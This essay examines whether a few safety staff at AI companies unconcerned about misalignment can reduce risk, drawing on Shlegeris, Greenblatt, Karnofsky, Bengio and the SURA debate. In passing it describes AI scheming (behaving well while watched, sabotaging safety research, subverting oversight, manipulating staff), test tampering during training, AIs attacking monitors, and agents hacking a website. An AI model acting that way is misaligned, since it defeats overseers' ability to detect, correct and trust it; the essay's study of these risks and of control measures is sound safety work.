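# Can a few dozen safety staff change outcomes at an AI developer that does not share their concern?

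## The question: a few safety staff in a company that does not share their concern

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems employ thousands of people to make those systems more capable and far fewer to keep them from doing serious harm. Some of these safety staff worry in particular that a very capable system will pursue goals nobody gave it and that people will be unable to stop it. Leaders at some companies say they share this worry. Where leaders do not, employees who take it seriously have to work around managers who consider it a distraction. Whether ten or thirty such employees can make any difference matters to people deciding whether to join them or quit, and to outside researchers deciding what kind of company to plan for.

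### Misalignment, and why some people fear it

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. The system produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the system toward whatever scored well. Usually that is close to what the engineers wanted, but not always. If they score a coding system on whether its software passes a set of tests, it may learn to write good software or to tamper with the tests, since both earn the same score.

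An unintended aim is a nuisance in a weak AI system, but the fear of catastrophe concerns systems capable enough to model their own situation. If such a system has an aim that its developers would remove if they found it, behaving well while they watch serves that aim better than revealing it. Researchers call this scheming. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit has outside experts grade AI companies twice a year, lists what a scheming system might try: acquiring resources without permission, sabotaging safety research, subverting oversight and manipulating staff. This could well start inside the company, since employees there are usually the first to give a new model long tasks with real consequences. If the model also helps write the code that trains its successor, it could pass its aims on. And if it works faster than anyone can read, nobody may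 notice in time to stop it.

The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) describes researchers who think the industry is moving too fast for safety measures to keep up. By then, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Others in the industry, including some who run AI companies, think these concerns are unfounded.

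### What makes a developer unconcerned

An unconcerned developer is an AI company whose leadership gives little weight to catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, whatever it says about safety in general. The idea owes most to Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*. He works at Redwood Research, a group that designs safeguards meant to hold even if the AI is misaligned, and he distinguishes four levels of caution:

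- *The safety case.* The developer will not proceed without a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is very low. Shlegeris usually takes this to mean less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% if a model is trying hard to get round the safeguards. He doubts that companies under competitive pressure will hold themselves to it.
- *The rushed reasonable developer.* The leaders take the risk seriously but are in a great hurry, so they apply safeguards less carefully and seldom err on the side of caution.
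- *The rushed unreasonable developer.* The company is bad at putting safety measures in place and unwilling to spend much effort on them.
- *The existential war.* The developer is fighting an enemy and does not care whether it loses to that enemy or to its own AI, so it will accept almost any risk.

An unconcerned developer belongs at the third level. Shlegeris imagines one that "pays lip service to AI risk broadly construed" but ignores misalignment, and that has ten worried people on its staff. He thinks this could happen if one careless company is clearly ahead, or if several companies are about equally advanced. In the second case, he thinks it very likely that at least some of them are careless.

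The border with the second level can shift, because leaders who fully believe the case for caution can still, under enough pressure, behave much like leaders who don't. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's current policy makes a pause depend partly on what its competitors do.

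Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the possibilities by political will, meaning how much governments and companies will give up for safety, and by the resulting lead time. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly and under control. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company has no such help and uses its own lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, then hands further work, perhaps crudely, to AI systems it hopes it can trust. Under Plan D, the company is unwilling to use its lead this way. A small team inside, with little backing and limited computing power, tries to lower the risk, get useful research out of the models and prepare for a handover that might plausibly be safe. Under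 Plan E, almost no one is working on the problem, and the main task is to create political will.

Greenblatt judges the danger greatest under Plan E, yet he would put most effort into Plans C and D. Under Plan C, safety staff carry out a policy their leaders have chosen, while under Plan D they decide what to do themselves, as far as their leaders allow.

### How many safety staff there are

Public data on the number of AI safety staff are poor. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated in March that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of her column, reports about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It lists about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI,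 Elon Musk's AI company, which would leave some 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

Mentat points out that Olson's counting method is undisclosed and that "safety" may include policy staff and content moderators as well as researchers on misalignment. The share working on misalignment is therefore probably well below 3.4%. The xAI figure matches The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, which cites two people as saying that the safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at rivals. But that team's job was to prevent major harms such as customers using the chatbot to build cyberweapons, which is misuse, a different problem from a model having aims of its own.

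The Future of Life Institute sought firmer figures for its July 2026 index by asking companies how many technical staff worked on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+", and it described work on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from bypassing the model's restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no headcounts. Olson's tally is still the best available, though it may already make the companies look better than they should. Mentat notes a report, published three days after the column, that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce. The research group Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs grew within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

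A small safety team here means roughly ten to a few dozen people without strong support from leadership. That is much smaller than OpenAI's safety team and larger than xAI's was in 2025. On headcount alone, xAI looked closer to Plan E than to Plan D.

### Which developers fit the description

No company calls itself unconcerned, and Shlegeris doesn't name one that is. The index is the closest thing to a survey of companies' concern. Its seven reviewers graded nine companies on "existential safety" (their preparations for extreme risks from future systems). Its staff also counted each company's published research on such risks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the nine did not answer the institute's questions.

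| Developer | Existential safety grade | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | 46 | Yes |
| OpenAI | D+ | 28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | D | 40 | Yes |
| Meta | F | 9 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | 4 | No |
| Z.ai | F | 0 | Yes |
| xAI | F | 0 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0 | No |

Silence counts against a company in an exercise like this, but it can have causes other than a lack of concern. Z.ai told the institute that it has an unpublished internal strategy, and its chief executive has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. DeepSeek's leaders say nothing about extreme risks, but Beijing has told the company not to talk to the media without approval.

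Mistral, the French developer, is the clearest case because its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has stated his views. He calls warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics" and says that large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would shut out smaller ones. The near-term danger he sees is AI's influence on how people think and vote. His disagreement is reasoned, and a safety team at Mistral would have to persuade him or work without his agreement.

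xAI draws the harshest charges. The index's reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. Two former employees complained to The Verge, a technology news site, about a lack of safety standards, and one of them said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, as The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* recounts. An engineer, Devin Kim, is suing the company. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, ahead of a presentation on safety that he was due to give to its leaders.

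CryptoRank reports that Musk answered that "everyone's job is safety". He said that Tesla and SpaceX have no large separate safety department either, and that they make the safest cars and rockets in the world. He attributed some of the departures to a restructuring for speed. The comparison with cars and rockets is weakest for misalignment, because a scheming model might behave better when engineers are watching it, whereas a faulty valve would not.

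Musk also doesn't fit the label neatly. He told a jury in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", and in 2024 he put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20%. But in February 2026 he told xAI's staff that what matters is "velocity and acceleration" (Bloomberg, *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026). Both xAI co-founders who signed the statement on extinction risk have left. Judging by what reviewers could find of its staffing, research and plans, xAI does not share the concern Musk expresses, and for the people inside, the staffing and plans are what count.

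In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called deception by AI one of the "longer-term theoretical risks". After a change of leadership in 2025, the company added loss of control to the dangers its safety framework covers. But the same revision replaced an instruction to stop development at the highest level of risk with one to continue with safeguards.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic can and cannot show

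Most of what outsiders know about safety staff comes from two companies that profess concern, Anthropic and OpenAI. In NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), both chief executives urge caution. Yet people have left both companies in alarm. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) had left. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in 2026 and argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants.

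Safety staff who lose arguments at a company that claims to agree with them might lose far more at one that does not, but this depends on what they ask for. At a company that has promised caution, they can ask for major concessions, such as delayed releases or a binding pledge to pause. A small team at an unconcerned developer would know not to ask for these. Anthropic's decision to drop a pause pledge is therefore weak evidence about whether busy engineers elsewhere would tolerate a monitor running in the background.

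Departures are also a crude measure, because a company that has hired only two or three worried people cannot lose many. Some people who leave in alarm are not safety staff. Newton (2026) reports in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew 159 million views, had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a model.

A safety team's success at a company that professes concern is weaker evidence about an unconcerned developer than a failure there would be. OpenAI has an AI system watch its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment, and the index describes it as a top-grade reasoning model working at maximum effort. Someone in charge agreed to pay for that, and OpenAI's experience cannot show whether an unconcerned developer would accept even a cheaper version. However, professed concern may not reflect actual concern. The index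 found that reassuring statements did not match conduct at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. If OpenAI's leaders care less than they say, its record is a better guide to unconcerned developers than it first appears.

One more safety employee might get more done at a company that shares their concern and still change outcomes less. Shlegeris says his argument for staying does not apply to Anthropic, where many others would put sensible safeguards in place anyway.

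Evidence from xAI is more direct, but it mostly concerns the text and images its products generate. The Washington Post, for instance, reported that safety staff at X, Musk's social network, repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could produce sexual images of children. A leader who sees content filters as censorship might still tolerate a few people checking whether a model is sabotaging the company's own code, but no public case has tested this yet.

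There are three objections to doing safety work at a company whose leaders do not share the safety staff's concern. The leaders may overrule the staff, or dismiss and replace them. The company may cite them as proof of its good conduct and win trust it has not earned, which critics call safety-washing. And their work may make the AI more useful and so speed up the growth of its capabilities, which is what they fear. Safety staff can instead leave, either quietly for a job where their skills might do more good, or by resigning publicly and explaining what is wrong. But the company then keeps building AI with one fewer person inside looking for problems.

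## The case for staying: ten people are much better than none

Shlegeris wrote *Ten people on the inside* in January 2025 partly because he thought people planning for AI risk were too optimistic. Much of their work assumed a responsible developer with a substantial lead over its rivals. If very powerful AI arrives soon, he thinks it pretty likely that at least some of the competing companies will do no more about misalignment than a handful of worried employees can manage by themselves. He argues that ten such employees would be "much better than zero" and could reduce the risk substantially if they were really thoughtful about it, though he doesn't claim they would make a company safe.

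### Easier to tolerate than to fire

The company he has in mind is, like many start-ups, a "do-ocracy", where people who want something done can often do it without asking for much permission. This gives the ten a reasonable amount of freedom to put safeguards in place. But they have little political capital, so if their work annoys people, nobody powerful is likely to defend it. Keeping them means paying for their salaries and computing power and putting up with whatever nuisance they cause. The company will do this only while it is easier than firing them, which would take some effort and perhaps cause some embarrassment.

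Their measures therefore have to use few of the company's resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team having 3% of the company's computing power. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* had persuaded him to go that high. The commenter reasoned that ten people out of about a thousand researchers would get 1% based on headcount, but managers might allow them more because some of what they want, such as monitoring the company's internal use of AI, makes sense for reasons besides misalignment. Other commenters thought 3% was far too high.

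The measures also need low compliance overhead, meaning they demand little extra effort from employees outside the safety team. Shlegeris expects the company to roll back any safeguard that makes other people's work harder. Suppose two safeguards work equally well. One is ready tomorrow but makes every engineer fill in a short form before starting a long task. The other takes the safety team six months to build, but nobody else notices it. A cautious company could sensibly start with the form. The ten safety staff would have to build the other one, because engineers with deadlines would complain about the form and the team would lose the argument. This is one reason Shlegeris favours research on AI control, the kind of safeguard Redwood designs. Many control techniques, though not all, keep most of their complexity inside a single team.

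He described the tradeoff more generally in June 2026, in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. A developer will give up only so much of an AI's usefulness for safety. In the simplest case, worried employees negotiate directly with the company, which accepts changes up to a fixed total loss of usefulness and lets them choose which. If a measure lowers the probability of catastrophe by *r* and reduces usefulness by *c*, they should start with the measures that have the highest *r/c* and work down the list until they reach the limit. Ten people at an unconcerned developer can do little to create the political will that would raise this limit, so they depend heavily on better techniques, which raise *r/c*.

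Employees have an advantage over regulators and the public. A company under outside pressure does what will satisfy the people applying it, which may do little to lower the risk. Staff who understand misalignment can better judge what to ask for, and because they work there, they can check whether the company does it. However, Shlegeris's example of bargaining power is a threat to quit, which is weak when it comes from people the leadership would hardly miss.

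### What the ten could try to do

The options are basically those of a responsible developer: gather evidence of risk, put safety measures in place, or do alignment research.

Evidence could increase the political will that the team lacks. If the leaders share the worried staff's values and only think misalignment less likely, good evidence might persuade them, and Shlegeris, writing for Redwood Research, says they would then be grateful for it. He also expects the evidence to be confusing enough that developers can partly discredit it. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* pointed out that an unconcerned company could block publication, or stop the research before it began, because the results might harm its interests. The commenter thought such a company might also be sceptical of research done elsewhere. Its leaders may therefore believe only tests on the company's own models, and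 may also be most reluctant to allow those tests.

Shlegeris's own work focuses on safety measures, such as monitoring and tighter security, meant to make it less likely that the AI escapes or causes some other big problem. This is the least politically demanding aim, since the people in charge only have to leave the team alone, not change their minds about misalignment. Commenters added that a company might want some of these measures anyway because they also improve the product, for instance by catching jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get round a model's restrictions. They also suggested that if even this aim is too ambitious, the team could stop trying to make things go well and work on averting the few outcomes that seem exceptionally bad.

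Alignment research has the most distant goal, a model that the team would be as comfortable as possible deferring to. Such a model could take over much of the safety work, but ten people with a small budget have to produce it while the rest of the company builds something more capable. Success is also harder to check. Shlegeris thinks outsiders can evaluate control more robustly than alignment, which matters when the company isn't sincerely trying to make a technique work.

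### One careless leader or several careless equals

How the ten should divide their time depends on how far ahead or behind their company is. If it has a clear lead, its AI is the most dangerous in the world, and responsible companies can't offset its carelessness by being careful with their own weaker models. Shlegeris suggests that the responsible companies should maybe put less effort into the risks from their own AI and more into safety research that the leader can use.

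If several companies are about equally advanced, the ten worried employees at the careless one should concentrate on preventing it from causing a catastrophe. They should leave AI-assisted work that would benefit everyone, such as general safety research, to people at other companies, who also have very capable AI and face fewer obstacles.

It may be hard to know which of the two situations applies. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* observed that companies keep important information about their capabilities private. A company may therefore not realise that it is far behind. The same commenter found it very hard to imagine an AI company yielding to a leader it considered irresponsible. A company that still hopes to catch up has an obvious reason to keep its safety researchers working on its own models.

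In both situations, Shlegeris expects many more worried people outside the careless company than inside it, some at other AI companies and some at independent organisations. The ten will never have time to invent, test and install everything they need. But if outsiders have already invented the techniques and done most of the testing, the ten can spend their time on installation, which only they can do. For this to work, the techniques must run on a small budget and require almost nothing from other teams. Shlegeris wants researchers to start on them now, before anyone knows which company will need them.

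Safety techniques brought in from outside the company may not stay useful for long. A commenter on the Redwood Research article would love to see companies adopt a set of easy-to-implement control techniques, but worried that AI systems are becoming good enough at hacking to undo many of the gains, since they could attack the monitors. Someone inside the company would have to keep replacing the techniques.

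### Why the first few people matter most

If a team starts with the measures that have the highest *r/c*, its first few employees can install whatever is cheap and obviously useful, and later employees have to look for harder or more expensive measures. Shlegeris would like every major AI developer to have at least some staff who work hard on misalignment with a minimal budget.

When people want to leave an AI company because they find it insufficiently cautious, Shlegeris usually advises against it if the company has very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He was replying to a reader of *Ten people on the inside* who asked whether fewer safety people should quit in protest. He said he had talked to many people who left leading AI companies for that reason, and he wouldn't usually call it protest. Most hadn't directly criticised the company afterwards. In most cases they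 had found it very unpleasant to work there and thought their research would go better elsewhere.

He exempts Anthropic because one more person adds far less there, though working there might still make sense for someone who wants to do research that other companies can adopt.

The argument therefore implies that safety researchers should go to the companies where they would least like to work. Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* shows how strong the opposite pull can be. Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, much of it studying risks from advanced AI. When he moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude, he acknowledged that the company might already employ too much of the field's talent. Concentration could encourage groupthink, and it exposes many people to one company's mistakes.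 He went anyway because he thought Anthropic was the best place to do that job, and he said he felt more comfortable there than he would at some of its competitors. If most safety researchers feel the same way, they will gather at the companies where each of them adds least to the safeguards.

In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) extends the advice to anyone considering an alignment job at a leading company, arguing that whoever took the job instead would be just as skilled but wouldn't care about human extinction.

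### Karnofsky on competitors who do not want to slow down

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company, and he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that he is "not exactly a neutral party".

Many people who worry about AI see the race to build it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing on. They compare working at a leading AI company to littering, which you should stop doing because the problem would shrink if everyone who thinks as you do stopped. Karnofsky accepts this moral rule but denies that it applies to the AI race, because too many of the competitors have no wish to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks,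 and some may not care about them. He says they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily.

He then supposes that everyone who thinks roughly as he does stayed away from AI companies. He expects that progress would slow slightly, because fewer talented people would work on capabilities, and that the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. All else equal, he would like AI to advance more slowly, but he thinks this withdrawal would do more harm than good because it would leave the field to people who don't share his concern.

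Karnofsky thinks a safety measure can influence such competitors if it is so cheap that they have little reason to refuse it. His model is Open Philanthropy's work on farm animal welfare. When that work began, many activists were trying to turn people vegan or hoped to ban factory farming. Open Philanthropy instead funded advocates who asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters could be enough to get a pledge, because the change cost the company little and the protest was bad publicity. Karnofsky puts compliance at around 50%, perhaps more, and calls this probably the most successful programme Open Philanthropy has had. He told Wiblin that it worked only because some measures were cheap for companies and still helped the animals. He thinks there is a long list of comparable measures for AI, and that somebody has to work them out.

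He argues that a leading company that cares about safety can do this because it has to make each measure compatible with staying competitive. It can also compete for recruits by being responsible, and publish what it learns about its own models. Neither would directly change much at an unconcerned developer. A measure that doesn't make the developer less competitive might, if someone there is willing to install it. This connects Karnofsky's case to Shlegeris's, because Anthropic can develop the measure, but ten people at the careless company have to make it work there. The egg campaign also relied on outside pressure, which a quiet internal team does not supply.

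Karnofsky sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy. But he gives humanity roughly even odds of avoiding catastrophe even if it stays reckless, partly because the first AIs of about human ability might do useful work under "relatively simple measures". A few months of such work could equal millions of person-years, some of it spent on making later systems safe. If he is right, simple safeguards only have to control these early AIs for long enough to get that work done, rather than contain a superintelligence.

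Another of his reasons for hope makes the ten people less important. He thinks the good side usually wins when it has 90% of the resources, and that responsible companies could use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones. If so, the world might survive one careless company among several. The ten would matter most at a careless company with a clear lead, because nobody else would have an AI strong enough to stop its AI.

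His account of the race is now partly out of date. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, reported in September that the chief executives of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If they meant it, the race among those companies is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than he allowed. An unconcerned developer does not want a slowdown, so his argument still applies to it. His confidence that companies will adopt measures that take little effort is less justified for such a developer. Anthropic has shown that a company can compete while spending effort on safety, but its leaders wanted to do both.

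### What the case takes for granted

The case for staying needs several things to be true, and people who know AI companies well dispute some of them.

- *A careless company employs ten worried people.* Shlegeris calls his scenario "scarily plausible". A commenter disputed this part of it, suggesting that the company might decide such people constantly cause problems and stop hiring them. xAI's safety team was already well short of ten in 2025.
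- *Some useful measures cost other teams almost nothing.* Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* disputed this more than anything else. Two of them put the number of such measures at "approximately zero".
- *The company would rather keep these people than fire them.* This is doubtful even where leaders profess concern. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of October 2026, wrote that OpenAI had fired all three of them the week before and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.
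- *The ten are unusually able.* Nobody in the discussion disputed that they would have to be. A critic thought that ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much, and a defender agreed that at least some of the team would need "serious hustle and political savvy".
- *They stay worried.* Salaries, shares in the company and the opinions of colleagues could all wear their concern down. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave, and to keep in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic. Halberstadt recommends announcing in public, before taking the job, what would make you resign, so that your friends can hold you to it.
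- *A person can do good at a company that does harm.* Carlsmith believes this. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, but he also knows several safety-focused people at institutions much more likely to be harmful, and he considers their work there both useful and morally right. Many of those who want AI development to stop disagree.
- *They could not do more good elsewhere.* A commenter replying to Halberstadt disputed this, arguing that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the advocacy group Encode probably reduce the risk more per person than the alignment teams at most AI companies. Both are short of talented people too. Halberstadt agreed that anyone with a more valuable safety job should keep it, and said that his own alternative was ordinary software engineering.

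In a June 2026 article for Redwood Research, Shlegeris still thought it reasonably likely that a few people using techniques that take little money or effort would be an important source of safety. But he was "less into this theory of change" than before, and relatively more interested in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He worried that years of looking at the problem from a company's point of view had led him to think too much about how to use weak influence and too little about how to bring about major changes. He expects AI companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% chance of AI takeover per year. Ten people could remove a good part of that risk, but what remained would still be more than any regulator would knowingly accept.

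## The case for leaving: stop helping and warn the public

Shlegeris starts by asking what ten people could do in the job, while those who want worried employees to leave start with what the company is building. They argue that if it could kill everyone, people who can see this should stop helping, regardless of what a monitoring system might catch.

### Bengio's letter to the people he trained

Yoshua Bengio helped develop deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. In October 2026 he wrote an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he had trained and to others who had learned from his work (Bengio, 2026).

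He complains that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with getting the next model out. The week before, he had briefed the UN Security Council on recent incidents in which people lost control of AI agents. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke there too, and he found their speeches very similar to his own, including the call to slow down. Yet he sees the companies giving safety research lower priority as they continue working towards AI that can improve itself. He accepts that shareholders, profits and competition constrain their leaders. But he rejects the argument that the United States must build it before China does, and each company's belief that it must build it first because nobody else would behave morally. He thinks no company and neither country is ready to build such systems safely, and he doesn't expect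 enough regulation in time.

In the letter, Bengio also admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, because he believed what he needed to in order to keep doing work he loved. He told himself that the catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would deal with them in time, until ChatGPT changed his mind.

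He doesn't accuse today's staff of the same thing, and says he isn't passing judgement on those who stay. He describes them by quoting Jacob Coxon, who told Time after resigning from Anthropic that people there had accepted that the race would happen, so they concentrated on trying to make their own work as safe as possible. Coxon called this a kind of fatalism, but it is close to what Shlegeris recommends and would call realism.

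One former employee's impression of one company is weak evidence about anyone's motives, and people can reach a true conclusion for bad reasons. Those who leave may have mixed motives too, as Shlegeris's conversations with some of them suggest. Bengio's experience is a good reason for safety staff to check their arguments with someone who has no salary at stake, but they can't infer from it whether those arguments are sound.

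Bengio also says that other people need the safety staff's skills. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that aims to build AI that will not scheme and will respect human safety instructions. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to the work in October 2026, and he says there is a plan to secure billions more. He writes that LawZero and similar groups lack time and "people like you". He is recruiting, so he has an interest in the answer, as Karnofsky does on the other side.

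He concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. A safety team at an unconcerned developer would have fewer resources, because the leaders decide how much computing power it gets. But the team's information might be more valuable, because several of the companies that look least concerned publish no safety research and outsiders have little else to go on.

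The complaint about the race applies only to some of the people who stay. An unconcerned developer is even less likely than OpenAI to slow down because its safety staff ask it to, and anyone who joins one hoping to slow it down should take Bengio's advice. But Shlegeris's ten want to catch a model that is sabotaging the company's code, rather than persuade the company to slow down, and catching it would lower the risk however fast the company was moving.

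### What SURA asks for

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, thinks that advice to quit has gone too far. At the end of October 2026, Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, gave the position he was attacking its name, which stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". By his definition, its supporters believe that stopping and warning others is the only ethical course, and they have no plan for what happens if the race goes on anyway. He attributes three demands to them, all directed at people who are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that misalignment is a grave danger:

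- Companies led by such people must stop, even if they expect their competitors to continue.
- Employees who hold this view must quit, whether they work on capabilities or on alignment, and even if they think their company is morally better than the others.
- Countries governed by such people should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect a rival such as China to carry on.

Because an opponent wrote this definition, some people who favour stopping don't think it describes their view. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a milder plan for companies. One company would stop its capabilities research and resume it if nobody followed. During the pause, its staff would keep their jobs and work on alignment and products. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, joined the debate at the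 end of November with *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He describes only what the view asks of an employee who thinks the company is reckless, which is to stop working there immediately and then explain their concerns to the media and to governments.

Alexander also wants AI development to stop, but by agreement. He hopes for a global pause lasting decades (his Plan A) and wants to keep a fallback (his Plan C) in case that fails. His Plan C is broader than Greenblatt's Plan C because it also includes Plan B and some of Plan D.

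Under the fallback, the companies that take misalignment seriously get as far ahead as they can. When AI is close to superintelligence, they agree to stop for as long as their lead over the nearest unconcerned company allows. They spend that time on alignment research, with help from very advanced AIs, and release the result just before the others catch up. Alexander calls this dangerous, but he finds it hard to think of anything better for a world that can't agree on a pause. He says that until about 2023 most people in AI safety expected to need a plan like this, and that newcomers now think it is a trick to distract them from the pause.

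### What the two sides dispute about consequences

Two days later, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied point by point in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He reads Alexander as saying that SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of four premises. Three are about consequences: alignment is close to hopeless, at least in a race; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations raise awareness and help bring about a pause. The fourth is that racing is wrong in itself.

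The first premise matters because SURA would give up the fallback. If nobody can align a superintelligence during a race, the fallback saves no one and we lose nothing by abandoning it. By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival lies in the fallback. Mowshowitz calls this the strongest point in the essay, but is very uncertain himself. He thinks alignment in a race might be close to hopeless or might be difficult but quite achievable, and that superintelligence could be ruinous even if people do solve alignment.

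The fallback also requires the developer to have a lead that it can use for alignment research. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), by a pseudonymous critic of the company, argues that Anthropic is already following something like this plan and will probably end up with a lead of less than a month. Greenblatt's version assumed two to nine months. A few weeks would allow very little alignment research, which would make the fallback much less valuable.

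On the second premise, Mowshowitz argues that anyone who advances capabilities uses up time the world needs to prepare. But Alexander's fallback depends on the more careful companies staying ahead. When a capabilities researcher leaves one of them, the world probably gains time if that company sets the pace and the others copy it. If the others are advancing just as fast on their own, the departure mostly shrinks that company's lead.

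The two men also disagree about the third premise. Mowshowitz thinks resigning while raising the alarm obviously works, but he takes Alexander to believe that SURA damages even the prospects for a global pause. The record of past resignations is a better test of the premise than either man's argument.

Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different numbers of people in mind. Alexander's main fear is that SURA would wreck the fallback. Mowshowitz agrees that it would if everyone acted on it, but doubts that one more person or group doing so would have that effect. He expects reasonable forms of SURA to help with both plans, though he admits the effect could go either way. In a safety team as large as OpenAI's, the effect of a single resignation is little guide to what would happen if everyone left, but in a team of two or three, one resignation removes a half or a third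 of the staff.

Irving does not think it is easier to persuade a company to pause on condition that others do than to persuade it to pause outright, because a conditional promise obliges the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing, which companies tend not to do.

All of this applies to companies whose leaders take misalignment seriously. In Alexander's fallback, an unconcerned developer is the competitor everyone else is trying to stay ahead of. Someone who improves its capabilities shortens the time left for alignment research elsewhere, so Alexander's reasoning gives that person a strong reason to leave. That reasoning has almost no bearing on safety staff at the same company. They can't help its leaders give up a lead to work on safety, because the leaders don't intend to do so. If these people should stay, it has to be for Shlegeris's reasons.

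### What they dispute about duty

Mowshowitz argues that if you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, you should probably stop, and ideally tell others to stop too. He allows for exceptions, but says you need "a damn good reason" to carry on. He isn't a deontologist, someone who believes that certain acts are wrong whatever their results, but he thinks that racing to superintelligence in present conditions looks evil by a deontologist's standards.

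Buterin has a different test, which he says he learned from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. Under this version of the Golden Rule and Kant's categorical imperative, people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks the fallback fails this test because, without its careful tone, it amounts to saying that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good guys, and that we should therefore build it before the bad guys do. A nationalist who wanted the United States to dominate the world could say exactly this and would then act in much the same way.

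Alexander once distinguished between weapons that favour whoever is right, such as logical debate, and weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin complains that Alexander now backs a weapon of the second kind. Buterin also suspects that in an ordinary conflict both sides have equally good grounds for believing they are right. If so, someone who overrides the other side for the sake of justice is hard to tell from someone who is selfish. He says he has only medium confidence in any of this.

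Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, quotes Alexander's answer in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026). Alexander says that he too prefers bargaining, and that a pause by agreement is his first and second choice. But if bargaining fails, he doesn't see why the better side should surrender. He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but he wouldn't ask one country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and he stays on Twitter, which he hates, because otherwise bad people would dominate it.

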